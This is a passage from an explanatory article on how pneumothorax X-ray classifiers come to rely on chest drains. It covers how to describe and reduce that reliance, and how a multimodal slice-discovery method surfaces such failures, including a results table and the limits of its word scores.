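Describing the errors by clinical group shows which patients are at risk, so a hospital can avoid using the classifier on them or have a radiologist check their X-rays first. Describing the errors by the suspect feature explains the misses and also predicts false alarms on patients with drains whose lungs have recovered, which the clinical description leaves out.

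A third description, that the model does worse on one sex, could mislead. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently on men and women, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. Olesen and colleagues noticed that drains were more common in one sex. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23% of men and 15% of women had a drain. When they tested on men and women with equal shares of drains, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. An auditor who had stopped at the difference between the sexes might have collected more X-rays of the sex with worse results without fixing the cause.

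Developers can reduce the reliance without naming the drain. Rueckel and colleagues trained another network, Algorithm 2, on X-rays in which people had outlined every collapse, so that it learned where the collapses were. Its AUC was 0.89 with drains and 0.83 without, a gap of 6 points. The gap was 17 points for Algorithm 1, which had outlines for only about half of its collapses. Algorithm 2 also had training data from more hospitals, which may have helped narrow the gap.

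### What an automatic search finds

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to medical records. Their program can combine embeddings of the X-ray, the radiologist's report and metadata such as the angle of the X-ray, and it clusters the cases as Domino does. To explain a cluster, it gives each word t in the reports the score

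DS(t) = average weight of t in the errors − average weight of t in correctly classified cases of the same class

The weight rises with how often a report uses the word and falls with how many other reports use it.

Liu and colleagues tested the program on three planted faults. In the first, a pneumothorax classifier learned to associate the condition with medical devices such as tubes. In the second, a classifier for enlarged hearts had few side views in its training data. In the third, a classifier learned from wrong labels on front views. The table gives the average precision at 10. Its last row shows the share of all errors that belonged to the faulty group, without any clustering.

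| Information used | Devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| X-ray and metadata | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| X-ray, report and metadata | 57% | 74% | 51% |
| Metadata only | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| All errors, no clustering | 47% | 30% | 67% |

More information didn't always help. Metadata worked best on side views because it records the view directly. For the device fault, the highest-scoring words consistently included terms such as "tube" and "line", so the program identified the right kind of object without anyone suggesting it.

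But the planted correlation was the reverse of the one in hospitals. Liu and colleagues linked devices with patients who did *not* have a pneumothorax, so their classifier would tend to miss collapses in patients with tubes, and "tube" would be common in the reports of those errors. In the real failure, the missed patients have no drain. If "tube" had an average weight of 0.05 in the missed patients' reports and 0.20 in those of correctly detected patients, its score would be −0.15, and it would not appear in a list of the highest-scoring words. The auditor would also have to look at the lowest scores, or search the false alarms, where "tube" should score high.

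Even when "tube" ranks first, it could refer to a feeding tube or a breathing tube. Someone has to look at the X-rays to identify the device, and then test whether the classifier relies on it. The program's output also doesn't show whether the classifier is meant for patients who already have a drain or for patients whose collapsed lung nobody has found yet.
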